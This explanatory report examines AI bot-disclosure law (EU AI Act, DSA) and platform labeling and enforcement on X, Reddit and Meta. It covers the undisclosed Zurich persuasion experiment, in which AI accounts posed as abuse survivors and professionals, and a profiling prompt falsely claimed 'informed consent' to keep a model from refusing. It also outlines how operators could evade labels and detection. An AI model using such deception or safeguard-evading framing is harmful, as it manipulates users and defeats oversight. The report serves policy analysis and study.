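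Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest platforms. In 2025 the German states proposed giving the state media authorities supervision in the media field, according to the state chancellery of Rhineland-Palatinate (Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz). The same authorities would then be responsible for both Article 50 and the treaty's bot notice. Only four months have passed since August, too little time to draw conclusions from the number of cases.

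### Where the provider's duty stops

A labeling duty on a provider like OpenAI has advantages because regulators know where to find the company, a fine would hurt it, and it has no wish to hide that ChatGPT is an AI. A single change to the product also reaches every customer. None of this is true of a covert operator, so it matters a great deal whether the law treats the company or the operator as the provider.

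With open-weight models, the operator of an influence campaign can itself be the provider. Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, such as chatbots, and not to the models inside them. A developer that publishes only a model has no duties under the article, though the European Commission encourages such developers to build in marking. An organization that builds an interactive system for its own use counts as a provider. An operator that downloads a model and connects it to a few hundred accounts therefore takes on the duties to disclose and to mark, and no intermediary company that wants to comply is involved. A lawyer might even dispute that the operator is a provider, because the definition refers to putting a system into service under one's own name, and a covert operator uses only invented names.

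The act also leaves a gap for providers outside the EU. They have to comply if people use their system's output in the EU, but the Commission adds that unforeseeable or unauthorized use should not by itself bind a foreign provider that doesn't offer its system there. A company that sells a chatbot only in its home market is therefore probably not responsible when an operator uses it to target French voters. The act does bind foreign deployers who foresee an audience in the EU, and posting on the open internet is enough to meet that condition. The operator is therefore responsible, although collecting the fine is still difficult.

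### Posts that staff approve

Suppose the government office with the 300 fake accounts shifts its focus from California's port to a German state election. Its employees still lightly edit each AI-written post and publish it by hand.

The German treaty probably doesn't apply, because a person operates each account. The networks would then have nothing to mark either, since their duty covers only posts that section 18(3) covers. Under Article 50(1), the office can argue that voters are dealing with its employees and not with an AI. The Commission accepts this argument when people have properly reviewed the replies and sent them as the main party to the conversation, but not when they merely could have stepped in. The argument would therefore fail if an employee approved hundreds of replies without reading them. If the office used a commercial service, the provider may have marked the drafts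 under Article 50(2), but a few edits and a copy and paste may remove the mark.

Article 50(4) does apply to the office, which is a deployer even though it sits abroad. Its employees don't count as separate deployers. The posts concern an election and anyone can read them, so the office has to label them as AI-generated unless it meets both conditions of the exception, human review and editorial responsibility. The Commission requires a reviewer who knows the subject to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. It rules out "cursory editorial approval", and changing a few words is not enough. Even if the office hired better staff and checked every claim, it would still need someone with editorial responsibility, whose identity and contact details should be easy for the public to find, and publishing its own name would end the operation.

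California's AB 410 would probably have let the office avoid labeling by relying on the same employees, but under the Commission's reading, human approval does not exempt the office without a named editor. An operator might still avoid labeling by naming a front organization, such as the research center in Latin America, as editor and having real staff review the texts. If the front is a genuine legal entity, it could satisfy both conditions while hiding the government that pays for it.

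Enforcement is the larger obstacle. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission applies this even to deepfakes that individuals spread on social media. Each of the 300 profiles looks like such a person. If a regulator proved that a machine wrote the posts of a supposed pensioner in Rostock, it would still have to show that an organization runs the account before it could establish a violation. Showing that would already expose the operation, so the missing label would hardly matter.

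### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online platforms, doesn't require anyone to prove this about a single account. It places heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Tsirtsis and colleagues list the main ones: the platforms must investigate and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse and elections; submit to independent audits; and give approved researchers access to study those risks. Article 34 also requires platforms to consider how deliberate manipulation of the service, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation, affects these risks.

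This duty is much better suited to countering covert operations than a labeling rule is. It applies whether software or an employee publishes a post, however much of the text a model wrote, and whether or not the operator cooperates. It falls on the platform, which holds the sign-in records and can see that 300 accounts behave alike. A platform that neglects it can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, twice the maximum percentage for violating Article 50.

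The duty is also much vaguer. It concerns risk across a whole service, so a platform could host the office's 300 accounts throughout the election and still comply if its risk assessment was sound and its countermeasures were reasonable. Tsirtsis and colleagues study AI editing tools that tilt users' posts in one political direction. They doubt that the DSA would do much about this problem, and they question whether the EU can enforce its technology rules effectively in the current geopolitical climate. The wording of Article 34 covers fake accounts more clearly than tilted editing, but the doubt about enforcement applies to both.

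The DSA doesn't require bot labels either. Its list of measures that platforms may take includes prominent markings on deceptively realistic images, audio and video, whatever tool produced them, but not on text. A platform can label automated accounts as part of its response to these risks, but it has to decide for itself what counts as automated and what happens to undisclosed automated accounts.

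## Automated-account labels on X and Reddit

A platform can enforce a labeling rule more easily than a state can because it holds the sign-in records, needs no court order and can suspend an account within hours, wherever the operator lives. X and Reddit both require automated accounts to carry a label. X, then called Twitter, introduced its label in 2021 as a badge for a few volunteers and later made it mandatory. Reddit introduced its label in March 2026, along with checks on accounts that behave like software.

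### A badge for volunteers

Twitter began testing its label in September 2021. A labeled profile showed a small robot icon, the word "Automated" and the handle of the person who ran the account. According to Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021), ten developers whom the company already knew volunteered 532 bots. About 500 of those belonged to one developer, Andrei Taraschuk, a software engineer in Colorado whose accounts post art. By comparison, Twitter was then detecting about 25 million accounts a month that it suspected of being automated or spam.

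The volunteers had good reasons to want the label. Taraschuk ran a Monet bot and didn't want its followers to think they were following Monet. Twitter had also deleted all his bots overnight around the time of the 2016 election, and an official label might make that less likely to happen again. Hannah Kolbeck, another volunteer, ran a bot that reminds people to describe their images for blind users, and strangers kept asking it whether it had a life. Twitter's researchers had found that people trusted content more when they knew more about who was sharing it, and expected the label to increase trust in these bots.

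Twitter released the label worldwide in 2022 and kept it optional. Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot* reported that the company would not audit the accounts that adopted it and that owners of "bad bots" could decline to use it. During the test, ETCentric's *Twitter Asks Developers to ID ‘Good Bots’ Using New Badge* (2021) noted that the label would not flag bots that spread misinformation or spam.

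The owner of a bot that posts earthquake alerts has reason to adopt an optional label, because the bot loses nothing by disclosing that it is automated and gains some trust. But a bot that poses as a retired teacher is useless to its operator once readers know that the teacher doesn't exist. Many harmless bots also stay unlabeled because their owners never hear of the option or don't bother to use it. The unlabeled accounts therefore remain largely the same mixture of people, covert bots and neglected hobby projects.

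Dante Clemons, the product manager in charge of the label, had a longer-term plan: "Ultimately you get at the bad bots by solving for the good ones." This is the sorting argument from the first section, and it works only if nearly all harmless bots adopt the label. That was unlikely because the label was optional.

The promise not to audit adopters also gave covert operators a possible use for the label. A government could run an automated "breaking news" account, truthfully declare it automated and link it to a manager who doesn't exist. The link leads to another Twitter account, which Twitter deliberately doesn't tie to a named person. Oliver Stewart, the company's lead researcher on the project, said that tying accounts to real identities would keep activists, journalists and members of persecuted groups from speaking safely. Kolbeck worried that even a link between accounts could expose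 some developers to harassment. Her example was the unknown owner of Editing the Gray Lady, a bot that posts whenever The New York Times changes a headline.

### From option to duty

X's current developer rules require disclosure from every automated account that uses its API, the official channel through which software can read and post. The account must turn on the "Automated" label, state in its biography that it is a bot and who operates it, and link to an account that a person manages. Bots may not hide that they are bots, like posts, or reply to users who haven't engaged with them first. Developers need X's approval before using AI to write a bot's replies.

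On paper this goes further than the laws in California and Germany, because an honest operator has to disclose both that software runs the account and who is behind it. But X's documentation is inconsistent. *About automated account labels* says that X's automation rules require the label, but also that the label appears once an account accepts an invitation to a test group. X's list of profile labels still describes the automated label as "currently in testing". A developer who read only the list could reasonably conclude that the label was optional.

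The labeling requirement covers bots that use the API. X bans software that operates the website through a browser, as a person would, even if the account is labeled, and the penalty is permanent suspension. An operator who avoids the API to escape notice therefore breaks a stricter rule, and not labeling the account doesn't increase the penalty.

Making the label compulsory matters most to owners of harmless bots, who now risk losing their accounts if they don't label them. It matters little to an operator whose fake personas X could already remove for inauthenticity. People who use software for some of their posts have the most to lose. When the label was optional, X could not penalize them for a missing label if a detector mistook them for bots. Now that unlabeled automation is itself a violation, they can lose their accounts because of the same mistake.

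### What the label did to engagement

In *Social Bot Identity Disclosure and User Engagement*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined how Twitter users reacted when bots disclosed that they were bots. They treated the company's #GoodBot policy as a natural experiment, a change outside the researchers' control that affects some accounts and not others. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in engagement for affected accounts with the change over the same period for similar unaffected accounts. As an invented example, suppose comments per post fell from ten to seven on bots that disclosed and from ten to nine on bots that didn't. The estimated effect of disclosure would be a loss of two comments per post, because the other one would have disappeared anyway. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same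 way.

The researchers found that disclosure reduced comments but not likes or retweets, and that the effect was stronger for more influential bots. Their abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

The result favors covert operators who want reach. Disclosure didn't reduce likes and retweets, which help carry a post to new readers and make it look popular. Operators who want to argue with people one at a time would lose more, because people are less inclined to reply to an account they know is a machine. The study measured engagement, though, which is an imperfect sign of whether readers believe a post. Bots that disclose willingly may also differ from covert ones, since their followers often came for earthquake alerts or paintings and had little reason to care who was posting.

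A Chinese study suggests that people don't always avoid a bot they can recognize. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, by Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, examined CommentRobot, a bot based on a large language model that the microblogging platform Weibo openly runs to comment on users' posts. Posts that received one of its comments drew more engagement from other people. An online experiment traced this partly to the quality of the comments and partly to the bot's identity as a bot. The people who wrote the posts did not become more active, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement*. Weibo's users knew who owned the bot and probably found it a novelty, so the study doesn't contradict the one on Twitter, but it makes it harder to argue that a label by itself drives readers away.

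### Eight platforms tested in 2024

In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested whether platforms enforced their rules against bots. They wrote a script that operated an ordinary browser, logging in, clicking and typing as a person would. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 generated the text and images. The researchers created accounts by hand on X, Reddit, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, LinkedIn and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The bots posted the word "test" or something equally harmless, and from June 10 to July 31, 2024, the researchers regularly checked whether anyone had flagged or removed the posts.

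Meta did the most to stop the bot. It suspended the first three accounts on both Facebook and Instagram as fake, and the matching Threads accounts were suspended along with the Instagram ones. The fourth attempt succeeded on each platform, though Threads first asked for a phone number. The researchers suspect that frequent logins led Meta to detect the earlier accounts. TikTok made the bot solve more CAPTCHA puzzles than any other platform did, which the team avoided by spacing its logins an hour or two apart. LinkedIn bans bots but did nothing, and X prohibits browser automation but took no action against the account or its post.

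The closest test of a labeling rule was on Mastodon. The rules the researchers consulted require a bot to tick the box "This is a bot account", describe its purpose and name its owner. The server they chose also asked users to disclose generative AI. The researchers did none of this, and the moderators didn't react.

Meta caught six accounts before two got through, so the paper's abstract is too strong in saying that all the platforms failed to detect the bots. On Reddit the bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created, and they acknowledge that it broke no Reddit rule. The posts were also so dull that a moderator had no reason to look closely, and for ethical reasons the bots never replied to anyone, liked anything or spread falsehoods. The test showed that one quiet, unlabeled bot could stay up on each platform for several weeks. It didn't show that 300 accounts pushing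 the same political line could do so, because such accounts leave patterns that a single one does not.

Even so, the researchers estimate that an operator could create a hundred such accounts in a few hours. Earlier studies they cite found a similar gap on Twitter, which often suspended simple fake followers while more than 95 percent of a sophisticated class of spam bots survived. Web searches in December 2026 found no later repeat of the test, and X in particular has changed its enforcement a great deal since the original.

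### X's removals in 2026

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a much blunter rule than the one in the developer documents, and the label played no part in it. "If a human is not tapping on the screen," Bier wrote, X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, "even if you're just experimenting." Social Media Today reported that he advised people with legitimate bots to hold off for now, or to use the official API if the matter was critical.

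In a wave of suspensions that followed in April, Bier said that X was removing 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). That is a pace of about 300,000 a day. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's X cracks down on 1.7 million spam bots* described an earlier purge in which X removed 1.7 million accounts in a week for posting spam replies, without saying how it had found them. Twitter's 2021 figure of 25 million a month, or almost 580 a minute, was for suspected accounts rather than suspensions. Such totals are hard to interpret, because a rise in removals can mean better detection or simply more bots.

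In July X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Bier said that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" went against the company's mission (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). A label would not have prevented the removals, since X requires approval for AI replies and bans unsolicited ones. One user thanked Bier but suspected there were "millions more left".

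Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports Bier's account that most of the 42,000 were posting platitudes about artificial intelligence to build a following and attract paid promotion from AI companies. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the last one. Bier said that X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, whereas Twitter had let such problems continue for months. X's blocking forces spammers to keep inventing new methods to stay in business, but a requirement to turn on a label won't stop someone who can adapt that often.

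Bier also said that 99.99 percent of spam on X was economically motivated. A month later, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts while investigating influence operations. If the percentage applied to accounts and all 200,000 were political, X would have had two billion spam accounts. Either Bier didn't mean the percentage literally or most of the 200,000 were ordinary spam, and X hasn't given enough detail to tell which.

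According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, only about 200 of the accounts had posted about data centers. These accounts blamed the centers for rising electricity prices and strain on the grid, using AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich at families' expense. X published a few examples but no list of accounts. X cited its Authenticity policy, which forbids fake accounts, rather than its labeling rule. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X also had not said who ran the accounts or how many people they had reached.

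In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years. DiResta worked until 2024 at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analyzed such networks, often with data from the platforms, and so has a stake in arguing that outsiders should see the data. But DiResta's questions are fair. X hasn't explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, or whether the 200 were a separate campaign or one theme in a spam operation. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience.

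In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the United States midterm elections. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or about 84 percent, had received no likes. An operator loses little when accounts like these are removed, because they had so little influence. DiResta still thinks removal is worthwhile, since a network left alone can build credibility. Removals used to do more damage to operators because platforms cooperated, so a network that one company found could be removed by the others. The observatory later found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had identified as part of influence operations, 81 of them linked to China.

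### Mistakes and liveness checks

Enforcement on this scale also catches genuine users, and *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in September that this was happening increasingly often. According to Search Engine Journal, one user who received a spam notice during the July removals asked for a review and was back about 12 hours later. X hasn't published an error rate. If one suspension in a hundred were a mistake, X would have wrongly suspended 3,000 people a day at April's pace.

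In October X began giving accounts that show signs of being bots a "liveness check" before punishing them (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). The user has to submit a selfie video or confirm with Face ID or Touch ID, the face and fingerprint locks on Apple devices. X plans to add the option of waving a hand in front of the camera. Most people wrongly flagged as bots can now clear the check in a minute instead of losing their account for a day. The check is harder on people who post anonymously because their government is looking for them, since they may not want to send X a video of their face.

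The check is a much greater burden on large automated networks than on small ones with staff. If X challenged each of 200,000 accounts and each check took an employee one minute, one person would need about 83 forty-hour weeks to complete them all. The invented government office could clear its 300 accounts in five hours. Its employees also publish every post by hand, so they satisfy Bier's rule about tapping on the screen and would seldom trigger a check. A liveness check is evidence that somebody is present, but not that each account belongs to a different person. Personhood credentials, discussed later, are meant to close that gap.

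In November X showed advertisers a measure that could reach the office's posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X is testing automatic tags on posts its systems judge to be AI-generated. The tags show why the system flagged a post and how AI was used in it. The author can contest a tag, and X can use the objections to train the system. Because the tags label content, they would cover posts the office's employees publish by hand, and they don't depend on the operator's honesty. They do depend on the detector, which has little evidence to work with in a short text that an employee has edited. X also risks annoying people whose own work it tags by mistake. Even with a correct tag, voters would learn only that AI had helped write a post about the port, and many honest campaigners use AI too.

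### Reddit's App label

Reddit announced its rules under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The company also had a financial incentive, since advertisers don't want to pay to reach bots. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* puts Reddit's advertising revenue at $726 million in the last quarter of 2025. Social Media Today links the rules to the covert AI accounts that researchers ran on the forum r/changemyview, which the next section covers.

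Since March 31, 2026, Reddit accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an [App] label on their profiles. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label, one for software built on Reddit's own developer platform and one for other automated accounts. Developers can register their bots, and those who did so before the end of June could qualify for a bounty for moving them to Reddit's platform. Reddit also notified the owners of accounts it had identified as automated. The label therefore depends less on owners coming forward than Twitter's did, because an account may be labeled even if its owner never heard of the rule. Reddit encourages people to keep automation and personal posts in separate accounts, which would reduce the number of mixed accounts that make bots so hard to define.

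Reddit restricts or bans unlabeled bots that it detects. In cases it calls rare, the company requires an account that shows signs of automation to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the check uses Face ID or passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device. Reddit is also considering World ID, which confirms people are human by scanning them with a metal orb. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wants outside companies to do the checking so that Reddit never learns a user's real identity and the outside company never learns the Reddit username.

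Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. It was already removing accounts before the label existed, so the figure isn't evidence that the label works. Web searches in December 2026 found no count of labeled accounts or of accounts that failed the human check.

Huffman's stated aim is that on Reddit "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not". As with AB 410, users may come to trust unlabeled accounts more, which would help any covert bot that Reddit fails to find.

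The rule does not cover people who post AI-written text under false names. Huffman called AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said the current focus was on making sure there was a live human behind each account. Any of the office's employees could pass that check with a thumbprint.

In July 2026, Reddit also began using large language models against brands and marketers who stage discussions that look like honest opinions (Vivek, 2026, *Reddit's AI is hunting brands*). The staged posts matter beyond Reddit because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini may repeat them as recommendations. Company executives and outside studies describe Reddit as one of the sources that chatbots cite most often, according to *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Detecting staged conversations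 doesn't require determining whether a person or a program wrote them. The same approach could in principle find employees praising a government's policy, although Reddit has aimed it at people selling products.

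## The undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

In November 2024, sixteen months before Reddit introduced its App label, University of Zurich researchers began posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum with about 3.8 million members, without telling its members or moderators. The forum's rules already prohibited bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. If a disclosure rule can constrain any covert operator, it should have constrained these researchers, who had an employer, an ethics committee and professional reputations to protect.

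### How the experiment worked

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply gives its author a "delta". Deltas are public, and the researchers used them to measure persuasion. They described the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft that they later decided not to publish.

A program filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model also inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, the software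 wrote sixteen candidate replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the profiling model's instructions falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. This was probably meant to keep the model from refusing. A sentence or two from the operator may have been enough to do so, as with the disclosure safeguards that Gausen and colleagues tested.

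Many of the comments came with invented life stories, and all those described here had passed the researchers' check for harm. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that others claimed to be doctors, lawyers or veterans, and that one argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

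The draft gives these success rates:

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The first two AI conditions are statistically indistinguishable, so profiling the posters seems to have helped little. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomized posts among the three AI conditions but not between AI and human replies, and because they compared the best of sixteen AI drafts with whatever human commenters wrote. They did check that the speed of the AI's replies didn't explain the difference.

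The researchers also excluded every post that had since been deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts their accounts had commented on when they wrote the draft. The Decoder gives later totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 percent. That is still almost three times the human rate but less than half the draft's best figure. The exclusion probably explains most of the gap. If the three groups were of equal size, the 478 remaining posts earned about 70 deltas, and dividing those by all 1,061 posts gives 6.6 percent. The draft doesn't specify whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts. If the human rate includes them, the table overstates the AI's advantage.

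### How the accounts came to light

Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts but lost 21 to shadow bans within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. The other 13 accounts ran for about four months and together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day. According to the draft, no member raised a concern that AI might have written the accounts' comments.

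A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), which is consistent with the researchers losing 21 of their 34 accounts. But Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true if Reddit's systems flagged individual accounts as suspicious without connecting them to one another or to the University of Zurich. Despite losing those accounts, the researchers collected all the data they needed.

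The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves, as they had planned to do once it was over. They wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Had the researchers kept quiet, the 13 accounts might never have come to light. An ethical backlash stopped the publication. The abstract of *How Far Did They Go?*, the study of the comments discussed below, describes the experiment itself as halted after the backlash, but the paper's own timeline has the data collection ending before anyone objected.

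### What breaking the rule cost

The moderators filed an ethics complaint, asked the university to block publication and published a list of the accounts. They told members that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. But one moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. The moderators objected to this study because the team hadn't asked and had actively manipulated members.

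Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Web searches in December 2026 found no public outcome of those demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit was doing more to verify that users were human.

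The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it called the risks "minimal" and thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, apologized and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

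After receiving the application in April 2024, the ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. The draft nonetheless states that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also complained that the researchers later added personalization without another ethics review.

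The team knew the rule and had been advised in writing to follow it, but broke it anyway. The rule itself led to the loss of 21 accounts in the first two weeks. The warning, the legal demands and the lost publication all followed from the researchers' decision to identify themselves. These consequences mattered because the researchers had careers and an employer that others could complain to. A government office running fake personas would never have identified itself to the moderators, so it would have lost the same 21 accounts and carried on with the rest.

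### The tactics in the comments

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyzed it in June 2026. The dataset holds 1,532 comments by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads, about 250 fewer comments than The Decoder reported. At least 20 of the 33 accounts must be among those that lost visibility early, so the archive may include comments that few members saw.

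Two researchers in Singapore had a language model, Llama 3.3, code each comment according to a fixed scheme. It looked for first-person claims to an identity, such as being a lawyer or an immigrant, and for references to the identity of the other person. It also recorded how the comment claimed authority and whether it agreed or disagreed with the poster. The results were:

- 43 percent of comments claimed an identity for the writer, 46 percent referred to someone else's, and 67 percent did at least one of the two.
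- 75 percent cited outside sources, such as laws or research reports, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. Only 4 percent cited formal credentials.
- 93 percent disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 73 percent also or instead conceded a point.

The figure for references to other people's identities is probably too broad to measure personalization. In one of the study's examples, the model flagged a comment about mental health diagnoses because it mentions teenagers. The researchers checked 100 of the identity codes by hand and found no systematic errors, but relied on an earlier study to validate the codes for authority and agreement.

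The study also used the model to check comments for eight kinds of argument that exploit common errors of judgment. The most frequent, found in 44 percent of comments, was using a vivid case as evidence that something is common. The abstract lists confirmation bias first among the triggers that appear "in the large majority" of comments, but the study found it in 24 percent, and no single trigger appeared in as many as half.

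According to the study, people on the forum make far fewer claims to authority, and when they do, they usually appeal to experience. The human figures come from earlier research on different threads, so some of the difference may reflect the topics. The archive also doesn't identify which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to tell whether the invented identities earned more deltas than plain arguments did.

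The identity claims still matter for labeling. Readers learn little from a bot label about whether an ordinary political post is right, but on a comment that opens with the writer's account of being raped, the label shows that the account is false. In this experiment, a label would have discredited the evidence in hundreds of comments. It would have mattered much less for comments that cited a law or a report, which readers can look up no matter who cites them. *How Far Did They Go?* concludes that disclosure rules alone can't solve the problem and recommends independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. That may be right, but none of these comments carried a label, so the data can't show how readers would have responded to one.

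### Whether disclosure would have spoiled the study

The researchers defended the experiment by saying that "an unaware setting was necessary". Paid volunteers in earlier experiments had known they were in a study, and people behave differently when they know. The researchers argued that only a covert test could measure the danger, because real manipulators don't announce themselves. They thought the importance of the question outweighed what they called a low risk to members.

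The researchers were right that a label would have changed what they were measuring, but they could have kept individual posters unaware without hiding the experiment from the moderators and Reddit. Their real difficulty was that the moderators would probably have refused, which is a poor reason not to ask. They could also have studied the question without live users, as OpenAI did when it tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, although that method couldn't reproduce a real exchange either.

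Later experiments withheld some information from participants, with their consent. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who agreed to take part without being told whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) hid the persuasion instead. Over eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

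Neither experiment fully replaces the Zurich one, because participants in the first knew they were in a study and those in the second knew they were using a chatbot. Only the Zurich team tested an AI that strangers on a public forum took for a person. But the team included no condition with labeled comments, so the experiment can't show how much the concealment helped. Members of r/changemyview also ask for counterarguments, which makes the forum closer to Kalla's open conversation than to his hidden one. The delta rates are therefore a poor guide to how well covert accounts could persuade people who never asked for counterarguments.

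### Why one case can't measure deterrence

The case became public because the university team broke the disclosure rule and then reported itself. A team that read the rule and dropped its plans would have left no trace, and one that asked permission first would appear only as an ordinary entry in the moderators' list of studies. The case therefore doesn't show that disclosure rules deter nobody.

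If twenty research teams had considered covert experiments on the forum and the rule had deterred nineteen, the public record would contain one scandal. It would look the same if only one team had considered an experiment and the rule had made no difference. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the rule deterred 95 percent of the teams or none.

Estimating deterrence would require comparing r/changemyview with similar forums that have no such rule, or with itself before it adopted the rule. Either comparison requires a count of undisclosed AI accounts, including unreported ones. In this case, members noticed none of the 13 surviving accounts, and the moderators learned of them from the researchers.

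## Meta's takedown reports, 2017 to 2026

The Zurich researchers told the moderators what they had done, but governments, parties and hired firms that run covert accounts almost never do. Much of what the public knows about these accounts therefore comes from the platforms that catch them. Meta has reported on such networks since 2017, when it described one linked to the Internet Research Agency. Its reports usually give a network's country of origin, the number of accounts and followers, and any spending on advertisements. Readers can use these details to ask whether a bot labeling law would have covered the accounts, and what the operators did after losing them.

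### How a takedown works

Meta removes networks for coordinated inauthentic behavior regardless of what they post, where their operators are, or whether a person or a program does the posting. Meta therefore doesn't have to decide whether an account is a bot, and a bot label wouldn't protect an account that lies about who runs it.

An investigation can start from an automated alert, research by Meta's staff or a tip. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes one case. In late 2025 the company removed 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages (public profiles for organizations and brands) and 294 Instagram accounts that people in Iran were using to reach Americans. The operation had begun on X in 2024. Its staff used cloud and proxy connections to hide their location. They built a small set of fictional "creators", such as an American political scientist with a PhD, to publish original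 posts. A larger group of "amplifiers" with less developed personas then liked, shared and commented on those posts to make them look popular. Meta's investigators used shared technical traces and habits to connect the accounts to one another and to Iran.

Meta names the people responsible with varying precision. It attributed one network to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military and another, "with high confidence", to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked 39 Facebook and 26 Instagram accounts to "individuals associated with the US military", without blaming the military itself. Often Meta names only a country. The reports usually give the conclusion without the evidence, so outsiders must take much of the attribution on trust.

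Meta then removes all the accounts and Pages together. According to Meta's *Threat disruptions* page, this makes it harder for a group to come back than removing accounts one by one. It also makes a mistake more serious. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) announced a rule change to help genuine communities stay online when an operation has targeted or taken over their groups.

After removing a network, Meta watches for its return. The Iranian operators lost their best personas in the takedown but came back quickly with cruder methods. Their new accounts posted almost nothing except comments and had little backstory. Some joined conversations about protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, probably as a reserve. Automated systems caught some of these accounts and staff removed the rest.

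### The size of the record

In December 2022 Meta announced that it had passed 200 takedowns, but it described the total in two ways. The *Threat disruptions* page counts influence operations together with cyber espionage, mass reporting (filing false complaints to get someone's account removed) and brigading (ganging up on people to harass or silence them). *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) applies the figure to coordinated inauthentic behavior alone. This second version fits the earlier counts better, because Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) already gave a total of more than 150 influence operations, and the company had removed 52 networks in 2021.

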